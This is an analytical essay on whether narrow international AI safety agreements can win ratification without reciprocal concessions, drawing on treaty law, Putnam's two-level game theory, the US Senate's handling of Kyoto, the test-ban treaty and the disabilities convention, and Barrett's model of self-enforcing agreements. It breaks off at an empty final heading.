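# Whether narrow international AI safety agreements can win ratification without reciprocal concessions

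## The question, and how a treaty becomes binding

In an international AI safety agreement, states try to prevent serious harm by accepting limits on how they, or the companies under their jurisdiction, build and use artificial intelligence. Such an agreement binds a state only if the state consents. For most important treaties, consent takes two steps. A government signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, which means accepting it as legally binding, usually after approval at home. Some signed treaties wait decades for ratification and some never get it. A common explanation is that the state would lose more than it gained by ratifying them. Applied to AI, that explanation leads to the following pessimistic claim.

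1. A state ratifies an agreement only if the people who must approve it at home expect to be better off with it than without it.
2. A narrow AI safety agreement leaves worse off at least one party whose consent it requires.
3. Only a concession beyond the restraint itself can make up that loss.

Therefore a narrow AI safety agreement fails unless someone offers such a concession.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true. The following sections test each premise against the theory of ratification, the record of earlier treaties and the agreements governments have made so far about AI.

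There are several ways for the argument to go wrong. Legislators might approve a treaty from which they expect no gain, out of conviction or party loyalty, or because few of their voters care either way. Each party might value the others' restraint more than it minds its own, in which case nobody is worse off and there is no loss to make up. Or negotiators might remove a loss instead of paying for it, by writing a weaker obligation or a later starting date. It also matters who the approvers are. A gain to the country as a whole counts for little if the senators or officials who must say yes do not share in it. (Political scientists call the set of agreements that these people would accept the country's win-set.)

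### The stages of a treaty

Most of the rules on making treaties come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980, UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition). The United States has never ratified it, but *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a legal guide for the US Congress, reports that American courts and the executive branch generally regard it as reflecting customary law. Under these rules a treaty passes through negotiation, signature, ratification, entry into force and compliance, and it can fail at any stage.

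Government representatives negotiate the text of a treaty. All the states that took part must consent to adopting the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it. An agreement between two governments therefore fails at this stage if either refuses. A state that is outvoted at a conference can still decline to join the treaty.

When a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it has not yet consented to be bound. Signature expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If a government signed a treaty that capped the size of AI training runs, it would probably not have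 to observe the cap before ratification, but rushing to exceed it by a wide margin during that time might breach this duty.

During ratification, the domestic approvers decide whether to accept the treaty. Once they agree, the state exchanges a formal document with its treaty partner, or deposits one with whoever keeps the treaty's records. This process can take decades. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and Mulligan dates American ratification to 1988.

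Even then the treaty may not be in force. It takes effect on the terms written in its text, such as a minimum number of ratifications. If the text contains no such terms, every state that negotiated the treaty must first consent, so a single holdout can block it for all the others. Drafters who expect a holdout have good reason to write a threshold that the willing states can meet on their own.

Compliance is the last stage and has no end date. The Vienna Convention requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and does not let them use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. But a treaty of this kind binds states, and an AI company answers to the law of the country where it operates. In the United States, many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", so Congress must pass legislation before courts can enforce them. A country could therefore ratify an AI treaty and be fully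 bound to the other parties, but still have no statute that lets it make a company comply.

The rules on breach build some reciprocity into every treaty. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many members, the remaining parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Reciprocity also applies to reservations, statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins. A reservation changes the obligation to the same extent for the state that makes it and for its partners in their dealings with that state, so a government that exempts its own laboratories from inspection loses the right to inspect its partners' laboratories.

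### Who has to approve

Under the US Constitution, the President makes treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". With all 100 senators present, 67 must vote in favour and 34 can block. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, the threshold had a precedent in the Continental Congress, where treaties needed approval from nine of the thirteen states to take effect, and the small states liked a Senate vote because it gave each state an equal say.

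The President, not the Senate, ratifies a treaty. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, and a favourable vote empowers the President to ratify, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes. The Senate can attach conditions, and the President cannot ratify without accepting them. If a condition changes the treaty's text, the other parties must agree too. In 1795 the Senate consented to the Jay Treaty with Great Britain only on condition that one article on West Indian trade be suspended, and Britain ratified on those terms without objection.

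Whitney writes in *The President as Chief Diplomat* that the Senate has approved hundreds of treaties since the 1790s and rejected fewer than two dozen. These figures make approval look easier than it is, because treaties that the Senate never votes on don't count as rejections. The Genocide Convention, for example, waited forty years without being counted as one.

China's treaty statute has no comparable supermajority rule. The 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) gives the decision on ratification to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature. The State Council, China's central government, examines a signed treaty and refers it to the Committee, and the President ratifies it as the Committee decides. This procedure covers political treaties,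 such as those of friendship or peace; treaties on territory, judicial assistance and extradition; and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. It also covers any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification, so negotiators can bring in the Standing Committee by including a ratification clause.

Other agreements need only the State Council's approval, and some need only be entered in its records. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* summarises the State Council rules, in force since January 2023, on how government departments take part. The statute specifies only who takes the formal decision, not how China's leadership reaches a position beforehand. An unwelcome AI agreement might fail at that earlier stage.

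The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, concludes the EU's agreements with other countries. Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) requires the European Parliament's consent for most of the important ones, including those that have major budgetary effects, set up institutions for cooperation, or cover fields where Parliament legislates jointly with the Council. For other agreements Parliament gives only an opinion, which the Council need not follow. The most important exception for AI is foreign and security policy, because Parliament has only a right to be informed about agreements that fall exclusively within that field (Mańko, 2024). An agreement on safety tests for commercial models would probably need Parliament's consent, but one purely on military AI probably would not.

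### Legal forms other than the treaty

International lawyers call any binding written agreement between states a treaty. American usage reserves the word for agreements that go to the Senate. Mulligan reports estimates that more than 90% of the United States' international agreements have been executive agreements, which bind the country without a two-thirds Senate vote.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Binding in international law | Example |
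|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President, with two-thirds of senators present | Yes | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, with both houses of Congress by ordinary legislation | Yes | SALT I Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | President alone, on a claim of independent constitutional power | Yes | Vietnam Peace Agreement, 1973 |
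| Political commitment | Executive branch alone | No | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

The same two governments signed both 1972 agreements on 26 May, and both agreements limited strategic weapons. One was approved as a treaty and the other, the Interim Agreement, through legislation, partly because the negotiators meant it to last only five years while they worked on a permanent agreement. An agreement's subject therefore does not determine its form. According to Mulligan, no court has set a standard for which agreements must go to the Senate. The State Department weighs eight factors, including past practice, the preference of Congress, and how far the agreement creates risks for the nation as a whole.

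The Senate has tried to protect its role in arms control. When it consented to several arms treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements that limit US forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute, as amended, allows such limits through either a treaty or legislation. An agreement on autonomous weapons would plainly raise the issue. A limit on training commercial models might raise it too, since the same model can write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A President who tried to restrain private AI companies by sole executive agreement would have a weaker legal position, at least if Congress objected, because it is unclear whether courts would uphold such an agreement where the President's own authority is in doubt.

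A political commitment avoids these votes. It can carry moral and political weight, but a state that abandons it breaks no legal obligation. The argument about ratification applies fully to treaties and less strongly to congressional-executive agreements, which face a lower voting threshold. It gives no reason to expect that leaders will fail to make political commitments, whose weakness is that states may not keep them.

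### Three senses of "narrow"

An agreement can be narrow in subject, covering only one use of AI. For example, in November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech news portal Centrum.cz recalls in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

An agreement can be narrow in the number of states that join. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of President Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said the two agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. Only two states took part, and under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The understanding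 has weak legal standing even between those two. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and the Convention's definition of a treaty requires written form. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no specific limits on military systems. The understanding is best read as a political commitment whose content the two sides describe differently.

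Finally, an agreement can be narrow in the developers it regulates. A treaty might require its members to inspect only companies that use more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. Every member would have the same legal duty, but in practice the burden would fall on the few countries that are home to frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

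The premise that some party ends up worse off is most plausible for this last sense. A government may give up almost nothing by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons if it had no wish to do otherwise. But a rule that slows one country's leading companies and not their foreign rivals clearly leaves those companies worse off.

### Three kinds of concession

A reciprocal concession is anything a party receives in return for accepting an obligation. In mutual restraint, each party accepts a limit in exchange for the other's limit and receives nothing else. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding took this form, with both sides accepting the same rule while the United States kept tightening its controls on AI chips. A side payment is money, technology, access or a policy favour that makes an otherwise unattractive agreement worth accepting. It can also go to domestic legislators,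 agencies or firms whose support is needed for ratification. Issue linkage combines two or more subjects in one bargain, so that a gain on one, or an escape from a penalty, offsets a loss on another. Side payments and linkage are hard to separate in practice, since a favour on trade could count as either.

An example with invented numbers shows why the kind matters. Two countries each have one frontier developer, and a proposed treaty would slow both. Each government puts the loss from slowing its own developer at 3 and the gain from slowing the other's at 5. Each has a net gain of 2, so both can ratify without any payment or linkage.

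Now suppose the treaty regulates only developers above a certain size, and the second country's developer falls just below it. The first country would bear a cost of 3 and gain nothing, so it refuses. The second would gain 5 at no cost, so it could offer the first something worth between 3 and 5, either money or a concession on another issue, and leave both better off. The two could also restore the original bargain by lowering the size threshold so that it covers both developers.

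The treaty that slowed both developers is a counterexample to the general claim if only side payments and linkage count as reciprocal concessions. If equal restraint also counts, the treaty did need a concession, but the claim becomes close to trivial, because it amounts to saying that a state will not give something up for nothing. The argument at the start of this section is about a concession "beyond the restraint itself", so the stricter meaning applies and the claim is worth testing.

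The example also assumes that each government believes the other will comply. If the first government thinks the other is only 50% likely to comply, its expected benefit falls from 5 to 2.5, below its cost of 3. The treaty then fails without a payment, though it needed none before.

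## Why legislatures reject agreements that cost more than they return

In that example, each government decided by adding up the gains and losses for its whole country. But a senator can lose her seat for approving a treaty that is good for her country. The premise that states ratify only what leaves them better off therefore has two versions, one about the country as a whole and one about the people who approve treaties on its behalf. Three American cases test both versions: the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

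### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They face foreign negotiators at one, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and their own advisers at the other. A concession that makes sense in the foreign negotiation may be politically ruinous at home.

In Putnam's model, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's approvers at home accept or reject it. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the necessary majority at the second stage. Putnam uses "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out. The approvers may be trade unions or, as in Japan in 1930, the armed forces. The model therefore also covers the informal stage at which China's leadership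 reaches a position.

Legislators compare a treaty with having no agreement, not with a better treaty. If they would lose little without an agreement, they can be more selective, which shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements they would ratify. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets, make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them.

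Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Suppose country A wants an AI treaty to allow many inspections a year and country B wants few. B's approvers will accept any number up to 10. The minimum that A's approvers will accept rises with the size of the majority A's constitution requires, because a larger majority has to include more demanding legislators. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows one of Putnam's diagrams.

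```
Inspections a year    0    2    4    6    8    10   12   14
B accepts             ==========================
A, simple majority              ===========================
A, two-thirds                             =================
A, unanimity                                        =======
```

With a simple majority, A can ratify any treaty with at least 4 inspections, so the two sides can settle anywhere from 4 to 10. With a two-thirds rule, A needs at least 8, which narrows the range to between 8 and 10, and every treaty still possible is good for A. With a unanimity rule, A needs at least 12, which is more than the other country will accept. Negotiators then cannot produce a treaty that both countries will ratify unless someone changes what the approvers want or adds something else to the bargain.

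A small win-set therefore helps a negotiator up to a point. Putnam notes that during the Panama Canal treaty talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the text had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. A negotiator for an entrenched dictatorship cannot make that excuse as credibly. But the same constraint makes it more likely that the talks will fail, or that they will produce a treaty that is then rejected at home.

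Putnam distinguishes voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but chooses to cheat, and involuntarily when it meant to keep the promise but could not get approval at home. In one of his examples, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Other governments can find it hard to tell the two apart, and a government that has changed its mind has reason to blame its legislature.

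Fear of involuntary defection can make an agreement harder to negotiate. Putnam argues that if B doubts A can ratify, the agreement is worth less to B, and B will ask for a larger side payment. The risk is greatest when one party acts first. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to decontrol its oil prices. West Germany and Japan enacted their measures more than six months before President Jimmy Carter decided on his. Carter followed through, but if he had not, they could not have reversed what they had done. A treaty that binds nobody until both sides have ratified it avoids most of this risk.

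Legislators may also reject a treaty that would benefit their country. If they think the other country would settle for less, they can vote no and hope for a better offer. Putnam suggests that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have reasoned this way about the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that legislators expected the treaty to leave them worse off.

### Why a few losers can outvote many winners

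A supermajority rule gives extra weight to losses that fall on a minority. A treaty might bring a gain of 3 to each of 33 American states and a loss of 2 to each of the other 17, for a net national gain of 65. If every senator votes with their state, the treaty gets 66 votes, one short of the 67 it needs. An ordinary bill with the same effects would pass easily.

Losses can also be concentrated within a state. Suppose a treaty is worth $10 to each of a million voters and costs one large employer $8 million. The voters gain more in total, but hardly any of them will write to a senator about $10. The employer will hire lobbyists. Putnam argues that when costs or benefits are concentrated, the people most affected are likely to have special influence over ratification. A treaty can therefore also pass because a few exporters want it badly and few others are paying attention.

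In Putnam's account, the vote therefore depends on how gains and losses fall among the groups whose support is in doubt. A trade concession achieves nothing if it pleases a senator who was already going to vote yes, but even a smaller one may decide the outcome if it wins over an undecided senator. To win votes for the Panama Canal treaty, the Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements unrelated to Panama, such as public works projects.

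### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, limited greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. Less than five months earlier, the U.S. Senate had opposed such a treaty in *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The resolution set two conditions that any climate agreement had to meet before the United States should sign it.

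One condition was that an agreement setting new limits for industrialised countries also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries within the same compliance period. Developing countries included China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Because the condition said "limit or reduce", a developing country could promise slower growth in its emissions instead of matching the cuts of industrialised countries, so long as the promise was specific and had a date.

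The other condition was that the agreement must not seriously harm the American economy. Because an agreement had to meet both conditions, the Senate could still have objected to the cost even if developing countries had accepted limits.

The resolution gave environmental and economic reasons. It noted that emissions from developing countries were expected to overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015. It also warned that the unequal treatment, together with the size of the cuts, could eliminate American jobs and put the country at a disadvantage in trade. These concerns are connected because if a factory moves from Ohio to Mexico to escape a limit, Ohio loses the jobs and global emissions do not fall. This shift of a restricted activity to places an agreement does not cover is called leakage.

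The resolution asked that any climate treaty sent to the Senate come with a detailed analysis of its financial costs and an account of the laws needed to carry it out, but it contained no estimate of what the cuts would cost. On the day of the vote, the Republican politician Jack Kemp complained in a newspaper article, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), that the Clinton administration had been promising its economic model for more than a year and still had not produced it. Estimates made after Kyoto varied widely, largely depending on how many emission cuts American companies could buy abroad instead of making at home. So when senators took a position, they knew which countries would be exempt but had no agreed figure for the cost.

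The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes for the resolution, none against and five senators not voting. The resolution was not binding, it came before there was a final text, and a senator who wanted a strong climate treaty could sincerely ask for wider participation, so the vote does not show that 95 senators opposed Kyoto. Still, 34 senators were enough to block the treaty, and almost three times that many voted for the resolution.

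Under the Berlin Mandate, the 1995 decision that launched the negotiations, developing countries would take on no new commitments in that round, but the Senate now refused any agreement without them. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets did not overlap. Before the Kyoto conference, one senator told his colleagues that there was "simply no way" for the terms under negotiation to satisfy the resolution, according to the Congressional Record. He was right about the first condition. The American negotiators went to Kyoto with the kind of public constraint that is supposed to strengthen a bargaining position, but they returned without commitments from developing countries.

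The United States signed the protocol in November 1998, but President Bill Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. His administration said it would wait until important developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected even to the signature, arguing that the protocol did not meet the clear threshold the Senate had set. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told senators he opposed the protocol because it exempted most of the world and would harm the economy, which were the two Byrd-Hagel objections. The protocol took effect without the United States in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

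US senators who expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost more than it returned made their refusal known in advance, and two presidents with different views of the treaty kept it from a vote. The Senate first asked for restraint by other countries, and did not ask for money or a favour on another issue. Kyoto therefore supports the claim that senators refuse costly one-sided treaties, but gives much less support to the claim that only a concession beyond restraint could have changed their minds.

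### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear test explosions and, unlike Kyoto, applies the same rule to every party. It took three years to negotiate, and 155 countries had signed it by the autumn of 1999, according to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999), an account by an arms control advocate who supported the treaty. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, and Senator Robert Byrd answering "present", according to the Congressional Record. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

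The first of the two main objections on the merits was about verification. Critics argued that a rival might carry out very small explosions, or muffle larger ones underground, without being caught, and so keep learning from its tests while the United States kept to the ban. Supporters answered that the treaty set up an international monitoring network and allowed on-site inspections of suspicious events.

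The second was about the reliability of the American stockpile. Nuclear warheads age, and the United States had not tested one since 1992. Its laboratories were developing computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments to check that the weapons still worked. Critics doubted that these could replace testing indefinitely. Supporters thought they could, and noted that the United States could withdraw from the treaty if it had to test again.

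If cheating is hard to detect, the treaty is worth less, and if the stockpile might one day need testing, the country gives up more by joining. Neither objection is obviously a pretext. Most of the opponents did not want to start testing again. *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), a US government news report that International Information Programs published two days after the vote, describes a consensus among Senate Republicans that the country should continue its own moratorium on tests and that the Senate might approve a test ban in future. They objected to turning a policy they could reverse at will into a legal obligation.

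The treaty had expert support too. The Arms Control Association reported that Clinton campaigned for it with present and past chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, and that 32 Nobel laureates in physics had endorsed it. Even so, only four Republicans voted in favour, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Even with the support of all 45 Democrats, the treaty would have needed 22 Republican votes.

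Senators could have judged the treaty on its merits and still split largely along party lines, because Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about how far to rely on arms control. But verification and the ageing of warheads are technical questions, and so few Republican votes for the treaty would be surprising if senators had settled each question on the evidence. Partisanship probably changed some votes, though the roll call doesn't show how many.

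The timing of the vote was also partisan. The treaty had been with the Senate for more than two years, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to act on it. Then the majority leader, Trent Lott, who opposed the treaty, scheduled a vote at short notice, as AIP's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reported. Democrats had been demanding a vote but turned down his first proposal, for 7 October, and Helms told the Senate he found their refusal astonishing (Congressional Record). Once it was clear the treaty would lose, leaders of both parties tried to agree to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. The International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) describes how that effort collapsed on the day of the vote. Some Republicans who opposed the treaty, including John Warner of Virginia, had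 wanted to avoid the vote because of the message a rejection would send abroad.

Warner opposed both the treaty as written and holding a vote on it, so a delay would have spared the country a public defeat without changing his view. The schedule explains why the treaty lost in October 1999 instead of staying in committee for years. It does not explain the 19-vote gap, although longer hearings might have narrowed it. The treaty was the first arms control agreement that the Senate had voted down in the nuclear age, according to *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999). Presidents and Senate leaders usually keep a treaty off the floor when they know it will lose, as Clinton did with Kyoto, but this time an opponent of the treaty controlled the schedule.

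### The disabilities convention

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is the hardest of the three cases for the premise. It requires its parties to protect disabled people from discrimination, and it was modelled largely on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. On 4 December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour. With 99 senators present, approval required 66 votes (Human Rights Watch 2012), so the convention failed by five. All 38 votes against came from Republicans, and eight Republicans voted for it (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219*).

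The convention would have imposed almost no burden on the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 112-6* (2012) recommended approval with three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations. Together, these provided that American law already met the convention's obligations and that nobody could enforce the convention directly in American courts. The international committee that reviewed countries' reports under the convention could only make recommendations. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that joining would not require any change in American law.

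Supporters also explained clearly how the disabilities convention would benefit Americans. Other countries would have to come closer to American standards, which would help disabled Americans, including wounded veterans, when they lived or travelled abroad. The United States could carry on as before, whereas Kyoto would have required it to change while its competitors did not.

The debate transcript in the Congressional Record, *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012), shows several kinds of objection, most commonly about sovereignty. James Inhofe of Oklahoma feared that foreign officials would reinterpret the convention and press their reading on the United States. He and Mike Lee of Utah worried that an article making the best interests of the child a primary consideration might let governments overrule parents who teach disabled children at home. Others said the convention's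 reference to reproductive health might promote abortion. The committee had rejected an amendment from Marco Rubio of Florida meant to rule that out.

John Kerry, who led the debate for the supporters, pressed Lee to say how a convention that courts could not enforce would change American law. Lee replied that treaties can influence judges indirectly, through customary international law. He admitted that he could not prove where this would happen, but added, "If it had no effect we would not be here debating it today." Kerry had a much stronger case on the legal question, because the reservations and declarations dealt with almost everything the opponents feared, and the remaining risk was small and speculative.

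The objections about benefits were better. Jon Kyl of Arizona pointed out that China had ratified the convention but was considering a law that would allow indefinite detention of people suspected of having a mental disability. He asked what the United States would gain by joining if countries could join and carry on as before. Rubio said that rejecting the convention would take nothing away from what Americans had already achieved on disability rights. Putnam expects a small win-set in this situation. American voters would lose almost nothing without the treaty, so even a slight fear was enough to outweigh its benefits.

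Some senators also had procedural reasons to vote no. Jeff Sessions of Alabama said that he and 36 colleagues had signed a letter asking the leadership not to bring up any treaty in the "lame-duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. Thirty-seven senators are more than enough to block a treaty, so if they had all held to that position, any treaty brought to the floor that month would have failed. Charles Grassley of Iowa also complained that the majority leader had allowed no amendments. Kerry answered that the Senate had approved treaties in lame-duck sessions 19 times since the 1970s. One was New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, approved two years earlier.

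The convention's beneficiaries were organised as well as its opponents, so concentrated losses alone do not explain its defeat. Kerry listed 328 groups in favour, including the main veterans' organisations, and Bob Dole, a disabled veteran and former Republican leader, came to the chamber to support it. A letter against it carried the names of leaders from 40 organisations, many of them religious, conservative or connected with home schooling. The opponents had fewer groups but more influence over the senators whose votes were in doubt. Sessions reported about 1,000 letters against the convention and about 40 in favour. One senator's mail is thin evidence, but it suggests that the long list of supporters was not enough because the Republicans whose votes the treaty still needed had to answer to voters who feared it.

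The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 113-12* (2014) recommended approval a second time, with one more understanding attached. In January 2015, when 151 countries had joined, the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2015) still described American consent as something the Senate might consider.

### Whether a net gain is necessary or sufficient

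A legislature can reject an agreement even when the country would gain from it overall. The disabilities convention is the best evidence, because it would have imposed almost no burden and probably brought a modest benefit. The test-ban treaty may be a second example, but only if its supporters were right about verification and the stockpile.

These cases cannot show whether a net gain is necessary, because the Senate approved none of the three treaties. Testing that would require examples of treaties the Senate approved even though the country lost by them. Such treaties could exist if a White House can win votes with public works, as Carter's tried to do over Panama, because senators would then have reasons to approve a treaty that are unrelated to its value to the country. Kyoto shows only that an expected national loss can be enough to stop a treaty when nearly every senator takes it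 seriously.

The version of the premise about approvers holds up better, though partly because it is so hard to refute. Lee and Inhofe believed that the disabilities convention carried risks and brought no benefit, so they voted as the premise predicts. But if every fear counts as a cost, however poorly founded, the premise can fit any rejection. It is informative only when the costs can be measured separately from the vote. By that standard, it does well on Kyoto, fairly well on the test ban and badly on the disabilities convention.

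The three failures also called for different remedies. Emissions limits for developing countries would have met one of the Senate's two objections to Kyoto, and better means of detecting small explosions would have answered part of the case against the test ban. But a senator who feared for home schooling in Utah objected to being bound by an international body at all, and it is hard to see what reciprocal concession from another government could have removed that objection. An AI treaty with international inspectors would probably meet the same objection from some senators, even if it restrained China and the United States equally, and 34 votes would be enough to block it.

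## Why costly agreements lose members and compliance

The United States never became a party to any of the three treaties in the last section. Even a government that joins a treaty can later leave it or miss its targets, because the treaty may look cheap until the costs fall due. Canada missed its targets under the Kyoto Protocol and withdrew from it.

### Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002, promising to keep its average emissions over 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. It already knew that the United States, its largest trading partner, would not join. By 2009 Canadian emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. Canada could still have complied by buying emission credits from other countries, but in December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, said this would cost about C$14 billion and announced that Canada would withdraw.

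The protocol let any party leave on a year's notice, so Canada broke no rule by leaving. Its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the end of the period in which its emissions counted. If it had stayed and missed its target, it would have had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But that penalty was a deduction from a future emissions allowance, and no state had to accept a target for the next period. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol and refused new targets.

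Cost was probably not the only reason Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. The Liberal government that ratified the protocol had done little to cut emissions, and the Conservatives, who took office in 2006, had opposed it from the start. The C$14 billion cost estimate came from a minister defending the withdrawal. A more committed government might have started cutting emissions earlier and paid less to comply.

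*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018), a law review article, describes a common belief that treaties with overwhelming support at home and abroad have a lower risk of defection. The Kyoto Protocol had more than 190 parties, but it lacked bipartisan support in Canada, which withdrew.

Canada also lost very little by leaving. The other members did not raise their emissions in response, and they could not stop Canada from benefiting from their cuts. Benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself is called free-riding. The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) had already identified this weakness. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, but Kyoto contained nothing to deter free-riders.

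### The self-enforcing agreement

No court or police force can hold a sovereign state to a treaty it wants to leave. Economists therefore ask which agreements would survive on their members' interests alone. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyses environmental treaties this way. The simplest case of Barrett's 1998 model can be solved with arithmetic alone.

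Suppose N identical states each choose whether to restrain some harmful activity. A state's restraint costs it c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. Assume that b is less than c, so no state would restrain itself alone, and that c is less than bN, so every state is better off if all of them do it than if none do.

The states first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide whether to restrain themselves based on what is best for them as a group, and they carry out that decision. Each outsider decides separately, and none restrains itself, because b is less than c.

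If k members restrain themselves, each member gets bk − c and each outsider gets bk. The members will therefore go ahead only if k is at least c/b. If the treaty has more members than it needs, one can leave without the others giving up restraint, and it gains by leaving because it saves c and loses only b. Members keep leaving until one more departure would end the agreement. Everyone then stays, because a member that left would lose by ending it.

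The stable coalition is therefore the smallest whole number at or above c/b. (If c/b is itself a whole number, a coalition of that size only breaks even, and Barrett's version adds one more member.)

If b = 3, c = 10 and N = 20, full cooperation gives each state 3 × 20 − 10 = 50. But c/b is 3.33, so only 4 states stay in the agreement.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
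|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0, because the other three would stop |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| 20 | 50 | (none) | 57 |

A fifth member would get 5 by staying and 12 by leaving, because the other four would each still get 2 and so would continue. If one of those four then left, the remaining three would each get 9 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop and everyone would get 0. Each of the four therefore prefers to stay and get 2.

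The four members and sixteen outsiders together receive 200, compared with 1,000 under full cooperation. Every state would rather be an outsider. Barrett shows that if states choose in turn, those that choose first stay out, and the last few have to join. A government therefore gains by announcing early and credibly that it will never sign.

This example shows that the claim that states ratify only what leaves them better off "with it than without it" is ambiguous, because "without it" could mean that no treaty exists or that the state stays out while others join. Each state gets 50 if all 20 join and 0 if there is no treaty, so by the first comparison every state should ratify. But a state that expects the other 19 to go ahead anyway would get 57 by staying out, so it should stay out. The treaty therefore loses members even though it leaves no state worse off than if it had never existed.

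### Which assumptions matter

The model treats states as identical, so only their number matters, but real states differ. Barrett argues that banning ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The hard part was attracting poorer countries and preventing leakage to non-members. When states differ, those that gain most can pay others to join. Which states stay out also matters, because one frontier AI developer outside an agreement could undo much of what its members achieved.

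The model also leaves out punishment, except that members can stop restraining themselves. Requiring all 20 states to ratify before the treaty takes effect would not deter free-riding, even though under those terms a state that refused would block the treaty and lose its own 50. If one state refused, the other nineteen could each get 3 × 19 − 10 = 47 by rewriting the requirement and going ahead, or nothing by giving up. They would rewrite it, and the holdout would get 57.

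Barrett's result depends on the assumption that diplomats can always meet again and choose what is best for the group. If the nineteen could bind themselves to give up, full cooperation would hold. A low ratification threshold works against full cooperation because it makes holding out safer. Threats that do less harm to the members who carry them out, such as trade penalties on outsiders, are easier to believe.

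### What repeated play changes

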